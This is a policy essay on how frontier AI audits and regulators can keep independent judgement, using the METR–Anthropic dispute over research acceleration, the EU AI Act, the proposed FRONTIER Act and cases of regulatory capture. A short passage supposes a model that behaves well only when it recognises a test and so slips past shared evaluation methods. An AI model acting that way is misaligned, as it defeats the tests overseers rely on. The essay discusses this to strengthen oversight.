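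For 15 July, the two bodies considered the same threshold and much of the same evidence, and they agreed on most of it. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards thinking Anthropic hadn't crossed the threshold by that date. They disagreed mainly about what the public needed to know. "Less than 2" correctly describes 1.97, but 1.97 is only 1.5% below 2, a gap far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates. METR judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to an Associated Press story on Scripps News.

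The February report lacked good evidence for a conclusion METR accepted on other grounds. By August, Anthropic had better evidence and had included its doubts in the private version, but the public version left out too many of them. A better survey would have helped with the first problem, and Anthropic could have fixed the second by publishing a sentence it had already written.

### Anthropic's determination of 10 November

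Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, and its assessment changed across successive versions of its prospectus. On 26 October it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after the fact. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and said it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, it said it had met the threshold.

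The new determination rests on what Anthropic expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress. The day before, Anthropic had reported in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model didn't meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. Zinner points out that both documents can be right, since the system card covers a single model and the determination covers the company's research as a whole.

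There is good reason to count expectations, because a benchmark can show that research has sped up only after the research has produced a better model, and by then the company may be late in adding safeguards. Anthropic's reading is also stricter than one that waits for a measured doubling, so a developer doesn't always choose the most lenient interpretation of its own rules. But outsiders can't check the forecasts, because Anthropic didn't say which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and forecasts for future models were among the evidence it had redacted from METR's assessment.

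The public record also can't show whether METR changed Anthropic's mind. Anthropic issued its warning on 2 November, before METR published but after METR had spent 11 weeks working with Anthropic's staff. The company may have reached its conclusion independently, learned something from METR, or become more cautious before selling shares.

### A procedure for recording disagreement

METR and Anthropic should each write down their judgement before discussing conclusions with each other. A dated page with an estimate, a plausible range and an interpretation of the threshold is enough, and the independent board committee can hold both copies. METR met often with two Anthropic researchers who supplied data, analysis and feedback. It needed their help, but people who work together for weeks can lose track of who had an idea first.

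Early estimates can also make a later conclusion more credible. thezvi writes that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped METR analyse OpenAI's logs, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. If an auditor starts with a low estimate and ends with a high one, the evidence probably changed its mind. First estimates will often be wrong, and METR's own view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times, so both sides should be free to revise their estimates as long as they keep the old versions.

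The two sides should then correct facts together but not change each other's conclusions. The missing survey response in February was a factual error that anyone with the survey data could have fixed. Whether to call 1.97 "roughly 2" is a judgement, so each side should keep its own wording. If they disagree about which models to include, they can publish both results, for example 1.7 without the newest internal models and 1.9 with them.

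The auditor should log every change it makes after the developer comments. METR has set several useful precedents. METR (2026) reviewed both the February version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 and a revised version from March, and published both reviews with an appendix on how they differed. It did the same for the February report on automated research and recommended that readers use the original review. Otherwise, readers might have seen only the corrected report and its review, and never learned what had needed correcting.

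A short statement can be enough when little has changed. In their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. They say that Anthropic redacted nothing, that their conclusions stayed the same, and that its feedback led only to minor changes in wording and method. A log would let readers judge whether the changes were minor. A hypothetical entry might read: "The company asked us to replace 'understates' with 'describes cautiously'. We declined, because its own central estimate was close to 2."

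Each side should also state in advance what evidence would change its view. An auditor might agree to lower its estimate if hiring explained half the acceleration. A developer might agree to declare the threshold crossed if two successive models kept the index growing at twice the baseline rate. These conditions shouldn't depend on a single test, because tests become less informative as models improve. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026) that the relevant capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

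Finally, both judgements should appear in the same document on the same day. McCandlish replied to METR promptly, but on social media, where a board member reading the assessment a year later might not find his answer. The mandate's default rule for conflicting readings should apply until the experts agree. Otherwise, a developer could use the published disagreement as an excuse to do nothing.

### A sample disagreement record

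The record below applies this format to the Anthropic case. The entries on what would change each view are suggestions, and neither organisation has agreed to them.

| Item | Anthropic | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Has the company met its policy's doubling test? | How much faster are capabilities on well-specified tasks improving? |
| Date of the finding | 22 September 2026 | 5 November 2026, about October |
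| Baseline | Expected pace without significant help from AI, and the fastest extended progress without it | Anthropic's pace from March 2024 to October 2025 |
| Finding | Not met; progress at least 1.5 times as fast | About 2 times as fast; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| AI's share of the acceleration | No consensus among staff | Most of it, perhaps 80% |
| Position on 15 July | Publicly, below a factor of 2; privately, possibly above it | Plausibly crossed, though most of the relevant researchers lean towards no |
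| Internal dissent | Staff disagreed about AI's share | A minority didn't support the estimate of about 2 |
| Evidence the public can't see | Forecasts behind the November determination | Most of the evidence it found most informative |
| Would raise its estimate (suggested) | Two more models that keep up twice the baseline pace | Signs that AI can run important parts of training alone |
| Would lower its estimate (suggested) | A slowdown in the next two internal models | Proof that growth before October 2025 was unusually slow |
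| Later change | 10 November: threshold met, based on expected progress | None entered |

The first three rows show that the headline findings answer different questions, so a board shouldn't ask the two sides to settle on one number. It should ask METR whether its estimate meets the policy's test against both of the policy's baselines, and ask Anthropic which forecasts changed its answer between September and November. The board should add the replies and the company report that McCandlish promised as new dated rows, and leave the original entries unchanged.

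## Using audits in regulation without handing over the regulator's judgement

A regulator that receives an audit of a developer can accept it as proof, treat it as evidence, or repeat the work. Accepting it takes the least work, but the regulator then adopts both the auditor's measurements and its interpretation of the rule. Repeating every audit would take more specialists than most agencies can hire.

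### What each choice costs

METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic took about two and a half people 11 weeks, or roughly 140 working days. The other figures in this example are invented. Suppose a regulator receives ten audits of that size a year, each of its specialists works 220 days a year, and the auditor misses 20% of problems. A regulator that treats the audit as evidence spends 40 days on each one and catches half of the problems the auditor missed. A regulator that independently repeats the work catches 80% of them.

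| Choice | Working days per audit | Specialists needed for ten audits | Time before the regulator can act | Problems that both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept it as proof | 3 | 0.1 | A few days | 20% |
| Treat it as evidence | 40 | 1.8 | About a month | 10% |
| Repeat the work | 140 | 6.4 | About 11 weeks | 4% |

A government could easily afford six specialists, but few people can do this work and developers pay them well. The delay may matter more. If a major model comes out about every 110 days, as estimated earlier, a regulator that repeated every audit would often finish shortly before the next model replaced the one it had tested.

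A regulator can also treat each part of an audit differently. It might accept the auditor's list of documents, check a sample of the test results and repeat the one measurement the case depends on. Under the no-deference clause described earlier, it would still decide for itself what the rule means, which takes far less time than testing a model.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let aircraft manufacturers' employees do some of its certification work. Their employers pay them, but they act for the FAA when they approve a design. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing early in the project. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

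The aircraft had new software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too high. Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed and let it move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Some FAA staff who worked on the aircraft knew only about the earlier version. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings from a single sensor set off MCAS repeatedly, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

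The FAA asked an international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, to examine how it had approved the system. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) reports that the panel thought the agency couldn't have properly assessed Boeing's proposed certification work, because it knew too little about MCAS and had only "limited involvement". The FAA had also assigned too few specialists, according to Insurance Journal (2019). The panel also found that Boeing hadn't adequately briefed regulators about the system, according to Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019), and that it had put "undue pressures" on employees acting for the FAA.

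Claims Journal's *Safety Panel Says FAA Failed To Properly Review 737 Max Jet* (2019) points out that the panel didn't require its members to agree, so only a minority may have supported some of its conclusions. But a separate 18-month inquiry by the Democratic majority's staff on the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reached a similar conclusion. The committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blames faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, management's lack of transparency and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

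Congressional investigators also found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator. Federal guidance assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. Several of the employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, but the investigators found no evidence that anyone had told the agency.

AVweb's *Review Panel* quotes the international panel's view that the extent of delegation "does not in itself compromise safety" if the FAA is adequately engaged. The agency was supposed to keep the most safety-critical decisions for itself, but it depended on Boeing to learn which decisions those were. When Boeing made MCAS more powerful, a task that had looked safe to delegate became critical, and nothing forced the FAA to reconsider. In December 2020, Congress changed the law to make manufacturers disclose more about safety-critical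 systems. Before delegating certain decisions, the FAA must now also check the assumptions about how pilots will react.

An AI regulator could make the same mistake by relying on an old audit. Suppose an auditor clears a model in March, and in June the company adds a program that automatically restarts the model. The audit may still be accurate about the March version, but it is no longer good evidence about the version in use.

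### The PIP breast implants

European law leaves much of the checking of medical devices to private certifiers called notified bodies. Governments designate them, but the manufacturer chooses one and pays it. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland in 1997 to assess its quality system, the procedures a factory follows to make sure its products match the approved design.

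PIP had approval to use a medical-grade silicone gel, but it filled many of its implants with a cheaper industrial one. TÜV Rheinland visited eight times between 1998 and 2008 and gave notice each time. It never inspected PIP's business records or examined the implants. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later admitted that his staff hid the industrial gel before the visits. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons had put PIP implants into hundreds of thousands of women around the world. A French court convicted Mas of fraud in 2013.

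A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's Court of Justice what a certifier had to do. The EU court ruled in February 2017 that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But if evidence suggested that a device might not meet the requirements, the certifier had to take all necessary steps to fulfil its obligations. The court added that the system exists to protect patients, but that national law determines when a patient can claim damages.

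This duty does little against a manufacturer that hides the evidence well. Schmitt lost in Germany later in 2017 because nothing had given TÜV Rheinland sufficient cause for suspicion. In a separate 2020 case, the German court accepted that patients could in principle sue a certifier that breached its duties. In France, the Paris Court of Appeal held in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. TÜV Rheinland maintained that PIP had deceived it too.

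TÜV Rheinland's mandate was to assess whether PIP's procedures were adequate, but patients needed to know what was in the implants. An auditor of an AI developer's safety framework can leave a similar gap if it reads the testing procedures but never tests the model. The EU's later medical device rules narrow the gap by requiring certifiers to make unannounced visits at least once every five years and to test product samples.

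### Who decides under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act makes the European Commission solely responsible for enforcing its rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Commission does this through its AI Office. The rules began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, require a company to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

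The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, with access that may include the source code. It can do this when a company's documents aren't enough to determine whether it complied, or to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a risk from the most capable models that could affect the whole EU. The FAA had largely stopped using this kind of power. The AI Office still needs enough specialists to recognize when a company's answers are inadequate.

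The Commission selects a scientific panel of independent experts, which gives the AI Office a second technical view. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, it can issue a formal warning called a qualified alert. The Commission may then investigate, but the alert doesn't commit it to any conclusion. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a company, but it can't demand the information itself.

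Companies can use the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025, to show that they comply with the act. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified external evaluators test models with systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. They may skip the external evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one already evaluated, or if they searched early enough and couldn't find a qualified evaluator. A company that can't find one must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

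The company chooses the evaluator, and the evaluator's report normally reaches the AI Office with the company's own report on the model. The AI Office therefore needs to ask for the evaluator's measurements and a list of any requests the company refused.

| Body | What it can do | Whose view it can depart from |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Sets its risk thresholds and chooses evaluators | The Code's, if it shows another adequate way to comply |
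| External evaluator | Tests the model and reports its findings | The developer's |
| Scientific panel | Sends alerts and asks for information requests | The developer's, the evaluator's and the AI Office's |
| Commission, through the AI Office | Investigates, orders changes and imposes fines | All of the above |
| EU Court of Justice | Reviews decisions and can cancel, reduce or increase a fine | The Commission's |

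The Code could still become everyone's interpretation of the act. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, which means the AI Office won't have to work out each company's duties from the act's general wording. But signing the Code doesn't prove compliance, and the Commission can find that a signatory broke the act. A formal European standard would have more legal weight, because a company that followed it would be presumed to comply with the duties it covered. The AI Office should therefore develop its own interpretation before the standard is finished.

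The 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July, concentrated in the AI Office some supervision of AI systems built on general-purpose models, such as a chatbot from the company that trained the model behind it. It changed little for the models themselves, which the Commission already supervised alone. In November 2025, the Commission had proposed that the AI Office should be the only body to supervise these AI systems under the act. The final compromise kept that principle but left national authorities to supervise some fields, including law enforcement, border control, the courts and financial institutions.

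Data protection authorities wanted to keep their role separate. In a joint opinion in January 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor accepted more central supervision in principle but asked lawmakers to define the AI Office's role clearly. They wanted the Supervisor to remain the independent overseer of AI that EU institutions use, and they wanted new cooperation arrangements to preserve data protection authorities' independence and powers. A national authority can therefore still decide that a chatbot violates privacy law even if the AI Office is satisfied with it under the AI Act.

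### The FRONTIER Act

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Office. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements and can't force a developer to cooperate. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* describes a discussion draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, that would have established CAISI in statute and authorised $100 million a year for it until 2029, but kept its guidelines voluntary. For now, state attorneys general do much of the enforcement, as in California's lawsuit against OpenAI.

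Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, who sponsored the draft, introduced its frontier safety provisions as a separate bill in July. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security license auditors. The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to retain a licensed auditor for continuous assessment.

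Several provisions would help the regulator form its own view.

- The auditor sends each report to the regulator and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer can't negotiate changes before the regulator sees it.
- The regulator can see the unredacted report and supporting materials, and can order another assessment to reproduce the findings.
- If new information makes an earlier clean finding invalid, the auditor must file a new report within seven days of reaching that conclusion.
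- If the auditor finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

The duty to update reports addresses the problem MCAS exposed, but only if the auditor learns about the change. The Secretary, who heads the department, could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. A final order needs a written statement of the facts and the main reasons. The developer can have a hearing and go to court, but the bill doesn't require the Secretary to answer an auditor whose warning she rejects. Requiring a short written answer would make it harder for her to ignore the auditor's interpretation.

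The auditors would have to interpret a difficult standard. Under the bill, safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $50 million in benefits and has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $20 billion in damage. The expected damage is $20 million, so the safeguards are acceptable. If the chance is one in 200, the expected damage is $100 million and the safeguards are not acceptable. A safety auditor may know how to estimate the chance of a disaster, but would probably depend on the developer for an estimate of the benefits.

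The bill also gives auditors reasons to adopt the regulator's interpretation. It protects them from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. An auditor that follows the law and the Under Secretary's regulations, guidelines and recommendations can't be guilty of wilful misconduct. This protection might persuade firms to enter a risky market, but it also makes it legally dangerous to disagree with a recommendation. Congress could remove that danger by requiring auditors to comply only with the law and binding regulations to qualify for this protection. The licensing rules give auditors a reason to exercise their own judgement, because an auditor can lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to be unsafe and it hadn't identified the problem.

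Among federal officials, only the Secretary could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). This would spare developers conflicting orders in an emergency, but if the Secretary read "imminent" too narrowly, no other federal body could act on a better reading.

The bill has not become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as referred to committee on 23 July. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Obernolte hoped in September for a hearing in November and thought a floor vote was possible in December. But Democrats won both chambers in November's elections, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. If this Congress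 doesn't pass the bill by early January 2027, it lapses and must be reintroduced.

### Federal displacement of state law

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, with no time limit. Saxena reports that, according to Trahan's office, frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be federalized. The preemption clause is meant to end conflicting interpretations, but a state might argue that a law already in force isn't "new", and a court would probably have to decide what the clause covers.

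States would keep laws that apply to everyone, such as those on consumer protection, so California could probably continue its case against OpenAI, which rests on such laws. State attorneys general could also opt in to receive auditors' reports and sue under the federal act. But if the US Attorney General sued over the same violations, the state's case would stop until the federal one ended. It would resume only if a court dismissed the federal case without a binding resolution, so a weak federal case could end stronger state cases.

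The June draft would instead have barred state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, with exceptions for rules on deployment and use, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that this wording could also displace the three state frontier laws.

Trahan published an outline of her new version on 19 November. Its "floor preemption" would override state laws weaker than the federal one but let states keep more protective ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted ten days later that she hadn't released the full text. Someone would have to decide which laws are more protective. For example, a state might require one audit a year, published in full, while federal law requires two but allows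 redactions. A developer would presumably prefer an interpretation that let it ignore the state law.

The Trump administration has also tried to displace state AI laws without a new statute. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement declaring that federal regulation would preempt a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

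States have sometimes backed down before any court ruled. Colorado replaced its AI act with a weaker one in May 2026 while lawsuits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI were pending. In February the White House called a Utah bill on frontier AI "unfixable", and the bill died in the state senate after passing a House committee without dissent, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports. Other pressures may have contributed in both states, but a federal agency may be able to make its interpretation prevail without a binding decision.

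### One national rule or many

Matt Schruers, head of the technology trade group CCIA, argues that companies need one standard that works in all 50 states. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a debate in which he gave the example of online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the information they can keep to do it. He also warned that states might define AI products differently and that small businesses would bear the highest costs. CCIA's chief economist estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. But most of that is extra tax revenue from the faster AI adoption he assumes preemption would bring, so we can infer little from it about frontier safety laws.

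Protecting small businesses is also a weak reason to preempt those laws, since the laws cover only companies that train the largest models. A better argument for preemption is that a catastrophe wouldn't stop at a state border. Even Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill and opposes broad preemption, thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. A national regulator could also hire a team of specialists that few states could afford.

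Fiefia's main objection is that states can test different approaches and respond faster than Congress. Illinois, for instance, required frontier audits while Congress was still discussing them. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said of the proposed freeze. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), legal scholar Charlie Bullock called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged that its preemption would make it do more harm than good.

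The case against permanent preemption is stronger because the FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise, but not lower, the computing and spending thresholds that determine which companies it covers. If better methods let a smaller company train a dangerous model cheaply, then unless Congress changed the law, the regulator couldn't extend the act to that company, and states couldn't impose audits or incident reporting on it either.

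Alan Butler, EPIC's executive director, suggests that Congress match the strongest state protections and leave courts to resolve direct conflicts. That would give companies a demanding common standard without banning states from adding to it. If Congress wants a single law instead, it can still let several bodies interpret it. State attorneys general could bring their own cases under the federal act, and courts would settle the conflicts. Companies would face some uncertainty about how each state would interpret the act, but wouldn't have to file 50 different reports.

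### Working rules for relying on an audit

A regulator needs the power to obtain evidence without going through the auditor or the developer, including raw test results, interviews and its own access to the model. It also needs enough specialists to use that power. The FAA could have asked Boeing more about MCAS if more of its staff had understood what to ask. Like auditors, a regulator should limit who sees model weights and sensitive test results.

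The regulator should then recheck a random sample of the auditor's measurements, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. Suppose an audit contains 50 test results and five are wrong. If the regulator rechecks ten, it has about a 69% chance of finding at least one error. Rechecking 20 raises the chance to about 93%. But if only one result is wrong, a sample of ten will miss it 80% of the time. The regulator should therefore also recheck every result that would change its decision. The auditor shouldn't know in advance which other results the regulator will choose.

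Auditors should report serious findings directly to the regulator, even if the developer disputes them or the contract makes them confidential. The auditor should judge for itself whether a finding is serious, because if the developer had to agree, the developer's interpretation would decide what the regulator hears. Employees may talk less freely if they expect everything they tell an auditor to reach the government, so auditors should be required to report only serious findings and to keep the names of staff who reported them confidential. The regulator should treat such a report as a reason to investigate, not yet as proof.

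Finally, the regulator should write down why it relies on an audit each time it does so. It should first record its own interpretation of the rule, before it reads the auditor's conclusions, and then specify which measurements it accepted, what it checked and when its reliance ends. A page is usually enough, with any trade secrets in a sealed annex. For the earlier dispute about automatic restarts, the note might read:

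> We accept the auditor's records of 200 long tasks, after rechecking 40 of them. We agree with the auditor that automatic restarts are not human help, but our own reason is that the threshold exists so that safeguards are in place before a model can work without people. We do not rely on the auditor's view that the existing safeguards are adequate, because the auditor did not test them. We will stop relying on the audit on 30 June, or earlier if the company gives the model new tools or changes how it restarts.

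## Detecting that one body's reading has replaced the others

An overseer can lose its own interpretation of a rule without anyone intending it. Its staff may adopt the developer's interpretation through daily contact, or several bodies may borrow one auditor's methods. An industry standard can become the only test anyone applies. A regulator can defer to an auditor or dictate to it, and a government can absorb an overseer. The signs and remedies differ in each case.

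### Daily contact and the New York Fed

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises some of the largest US banks and places examiners inside them. After it failed to see the 2008 financial crisis coming, its president, William Dudley, gave David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, unlimited access to find out why. Beim delivered a confidential report in 2009, which Bernstein and Geier (2014) describe in *Inside the New York Fed*.

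Beim found that managers made decisions by consensus and that layers of vetting weakened examiners' findings. Examiners feared contradicting their bosses, and many people thought supervisors deferred too much to the banks. One supervisor told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officials asked Beim to remove the quotation, and he refused. He recommended hiring experts who would challenge the prevailing view, and rating employees on their willingness to contradict their managers.

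Beim later attributed some of the deference to a natural wish to get along with people one sees every day. In early 2012, for example, the Fed's team at Goldman Sachs questioned a deal that helped the Spanish bank Santander look better capitalised. One examiner worried that pushing too hard would discourage Goldman from disclosing similar deals, although the law requires banks to give the Fed any information it requests. Legal power evidently doesn't remove the wish to stay on good terms. METR and Redwood, which had no such power over OpenAI, had a similar worry about their report on the Hugging Face attack.

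### The Segarra dispute

Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who had worked in compliance at several banks, joined the New York Fed in October 2011 as one of the experts it recruited after the financial crisis. Her job was to determine whether Goldman Sachs had a firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. The Fed's guidance called for such a policy to set out how to measure, monitor and report conflicts. Segarra concluded that Goldman didn't have one. A Goldman executive had told the examiners there was no single policy, and in April 2012 the compliance specialists stationed at other banks agreed with her.

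In May a colleague pointed out that Goldman's published Code of Conduct had a section on conflicts of interest. Michael Silva, who led the Fed's team at Goldman, decided that this counted as a policy. He was willing to say that Goldman had the basic pieces but had to "dramatically improve" them. So he and Segarra both thought Goldman fell short, and their dispute was mainly about what the word "policy" meant.

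Segarra offered to let her superiors overrule her once she had submitted her conclusion. That would have left both readings in the file and given the Fed its binding decision. Silva pressed her to change the conclusion instead. A week later he dismissed her, saying the Fed had lost confidence in her ability "to not substitute" her own judgement for everyone else's.

The New York Fed (2014) publicly rejected her account, stating that it had dismissed her purely for poor performance, that she had no previous experience as an examiner, and that senior staff had taken her concerns seriously. Some colleagues had found her abrasive, and she sometimes interrupts people, including her bosses, in the 46 hours of meetings she secretly recorded. In court, the Fed called the affair a "non-actionable disagreement" over how to interpret one of its policies, according to ProPublica's *NY Fed Asks Court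 to Dismiss Fired Goldman Examiner's Lawsuit*.

Segarra lost her lawsuit, but no court decided whether Goldman had a policy or why the Fed fired her. ProPublica's *Judge Tosses Retaliation Lawsuit by Fired N.Y. Fed Examiner* reports that a district judge threw out the case in 2014 because the whistleblower law protected examiners who disclose information to a third party, not those whose bosses ask them to alter it, and because the Fed's guidance was only advisory. An appeals court affirmed the dismissal in September 2015, also because of the statute's limited scope, according to the summary in Midpage's *Segarra v. Federal Reserve Bank* (2015).

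The case does not prove that Goldman had captured its supervisor. According to Insurance Journal, Segarra did allege that Silva and his deputy feared Goldman would lose clients if its rating were lowered. But the argument about the Code of Conduct came from a Fed employee, and Silva had his own reason for wanting a milder finding. Fed lawyers thought Goldman did have a policy, and he expected to lose the whole case on conflicts if his team insisted that it didn't. Segarra also chose what to record, while confidentiality rules limited what the Fed could say in reply.

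The case is better evidence that an overseer's own pressure for consensus can erase an examiner's reading. Two compliance experts whom ProPublica consulted thought the Code of Conduct fell short of the guidance. Even if Silva was right and they were wrong, the Fed could have overruled Segarra in writing and kept her conclusion on file. The next examiner would have known that the question was open.

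### What bank supervisors changed afterwards

The Federal Reserve reviewed its supervision of the largest banks after the recordings became public. American Banker's *Fed announces supervision changes following internal probe* reports that 95% of the staff interviewed felt able to raise differing opinions, but the Fed had no formal process for raising them. The interviews presumably excluded people who had already left, such as Segarra. A company that reports similar figures for its safety staff should also have to disclose how many written dissents they filed.

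The Fed promised to develop such a process in 2016. The next spring, the *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2017) from the Fed's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), still found that employees' willingness to share their views varied between regional Reserve Banks and between teams within the same bank. An organisation-wide average can therefore hide one team where nobody objects, and that could be the team that oversees the riskiest company.

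In *Bank Supervision* (2024), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found a different problem at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another bank regulator. Examiners on the teams supervising two banks complained that managers changed their conclusions without consulting them or didn't welcome differing views. GAO didn't choose the teams to be representative, so the complaints don't show how common the problem was. GAO recommended that managers hold vetting meetings with examiners before changing a decision.

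Beim blamed layers of vetting for weakening findings, so a meeting alone won't keep a reading from being weakened. GAO describes a better safeguard at a third regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, whose procedures include recording disagreements between examiners and supervisors. An AI auditor could do the same for its embedded staff. It could also ask a colleague who never deals with the developer to read each draft, and compare how often embedded and outside staff disagree with the developer.

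GAO also recommended that the FDIC rotate the managers responsible for large banks every few years, as the other two regulators do. The FDIC disagreed. Rotation loses knowledge of the company, and an AI auditor with a small staff may have nobody to send instead. Such an auditor could keep the engineers in place and rotate only the person who signs off on interpretations.

### One auditor behind everyone's methods

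METR probably has more influence on how people measure the dangers of frontier AI than any other evaluator. It has reviewed four major developers, works inside two of them, and ran a pilot with Amazon. Its website says it belongs to a US government consortium on AI safety and California's cybersecurity task force, and works with Britain's AI Security Institute, which also helps fund it. Under a contract with the European AI Office, it helps with the office's methods for assessing the risk that people lose control of AI.

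These roles address the same question. Suppose METR's tests for loss of control can't detect a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. Developers that built their policies on METR's ideas might set thresholds the model appears not to reach. METR would clear the model, and the AI Office might see nothing wrong if it used a similar test. All three kinds of overseer would then share the common-cause error described earlier.

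The case for accepting this risk is strong. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that few organisations can do this work, and METR lists fewer than 30 technical staff. If METR stopped advising governments, officials would have to learn from somebody else, and most other people who understand frontier models work for the developers. An evaluator that has seen four companies' systems can also recognise when one of them is doing something unusual.

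METR's record also gives little reason to think that it has simply adopted the developers' readings. It publicly disputed how Anthropic described the pace of its research, and METR's own team disagreed about the estimate. But the risk of a shared blind spot depends on whether others with comparable access can disagree with METR, and so far few can.

The simplest remedy is to add a second source of methods rather than restrict the first. If governments and donors spent $20 million a year on evaluating frontier models, a tenth of that would pay six specialists about $330,000 each to develop different tests for loss of control. The AI Office could commission them to look for failures that METR's methods would miss, while METR continued its work inside the companies.

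Staff moves between evaluators can also reduce the number of independent sources. Ryan Greenblatt was at Redwood Research when he helped METR analyse OpenAI's logs, and METR now lists him among its technical staff. Anyone who counts METR and Redwood as two independent views should allow for this connection.

Auditors may come to share AI models as well as people. If two auditors used the same model to search 100,000 transcripts for signs of deception, both might miss the same cases. They could guard against this by searching a sample with a different company's model and reading some of the transcripts themselves. An auditor also shouldn't rely only on a developer's own model to judge that developer.

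### An industry standard as the only test

The Forum distinguishes between confirming a developer's work and testing its claims with different methods. An assessor confirming the work may repeat the developer's tests, review how it designed them, or check whether its conclusions follow from the evidence, all within the developer's own framework. If every developer adopts the same industry standard, an assessor hired only to confirm their work will apply that standard everywhere.

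The Forum's example of a biological weapons test shows what each kind of check can find. Suppose a developer gives its model 100 questions about dangerous pathogens and the model answers 40 correctly, below a threshold of 60. An auditor repeats the test and also gets 40. But if the questions measure general knowledge of microbiology, neither result shows whether the model could help someone make a weapon. Someone reviewing the test's design might notice this. An auditor who gave the model a realistic planning task might find that it can help despite its low score.

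Standards still make results easier to compare, because without them assessors design their studies differently. A regulator that receives five reports based on five definitions of autonomy may not be able to tell which company's model is most dangerous. A standard could specify how to record tests and calculate scores without defining what counts as dangerous. A buyer should be suspicious if auditors cite the same checklist every year and never report a danger it leaves out. One remedy is to reserve a quarter of each audit's budget for methods the auditor chooses, and to require the auditor to describe at least one gap in the standard.

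### Regulators that defer or dictate

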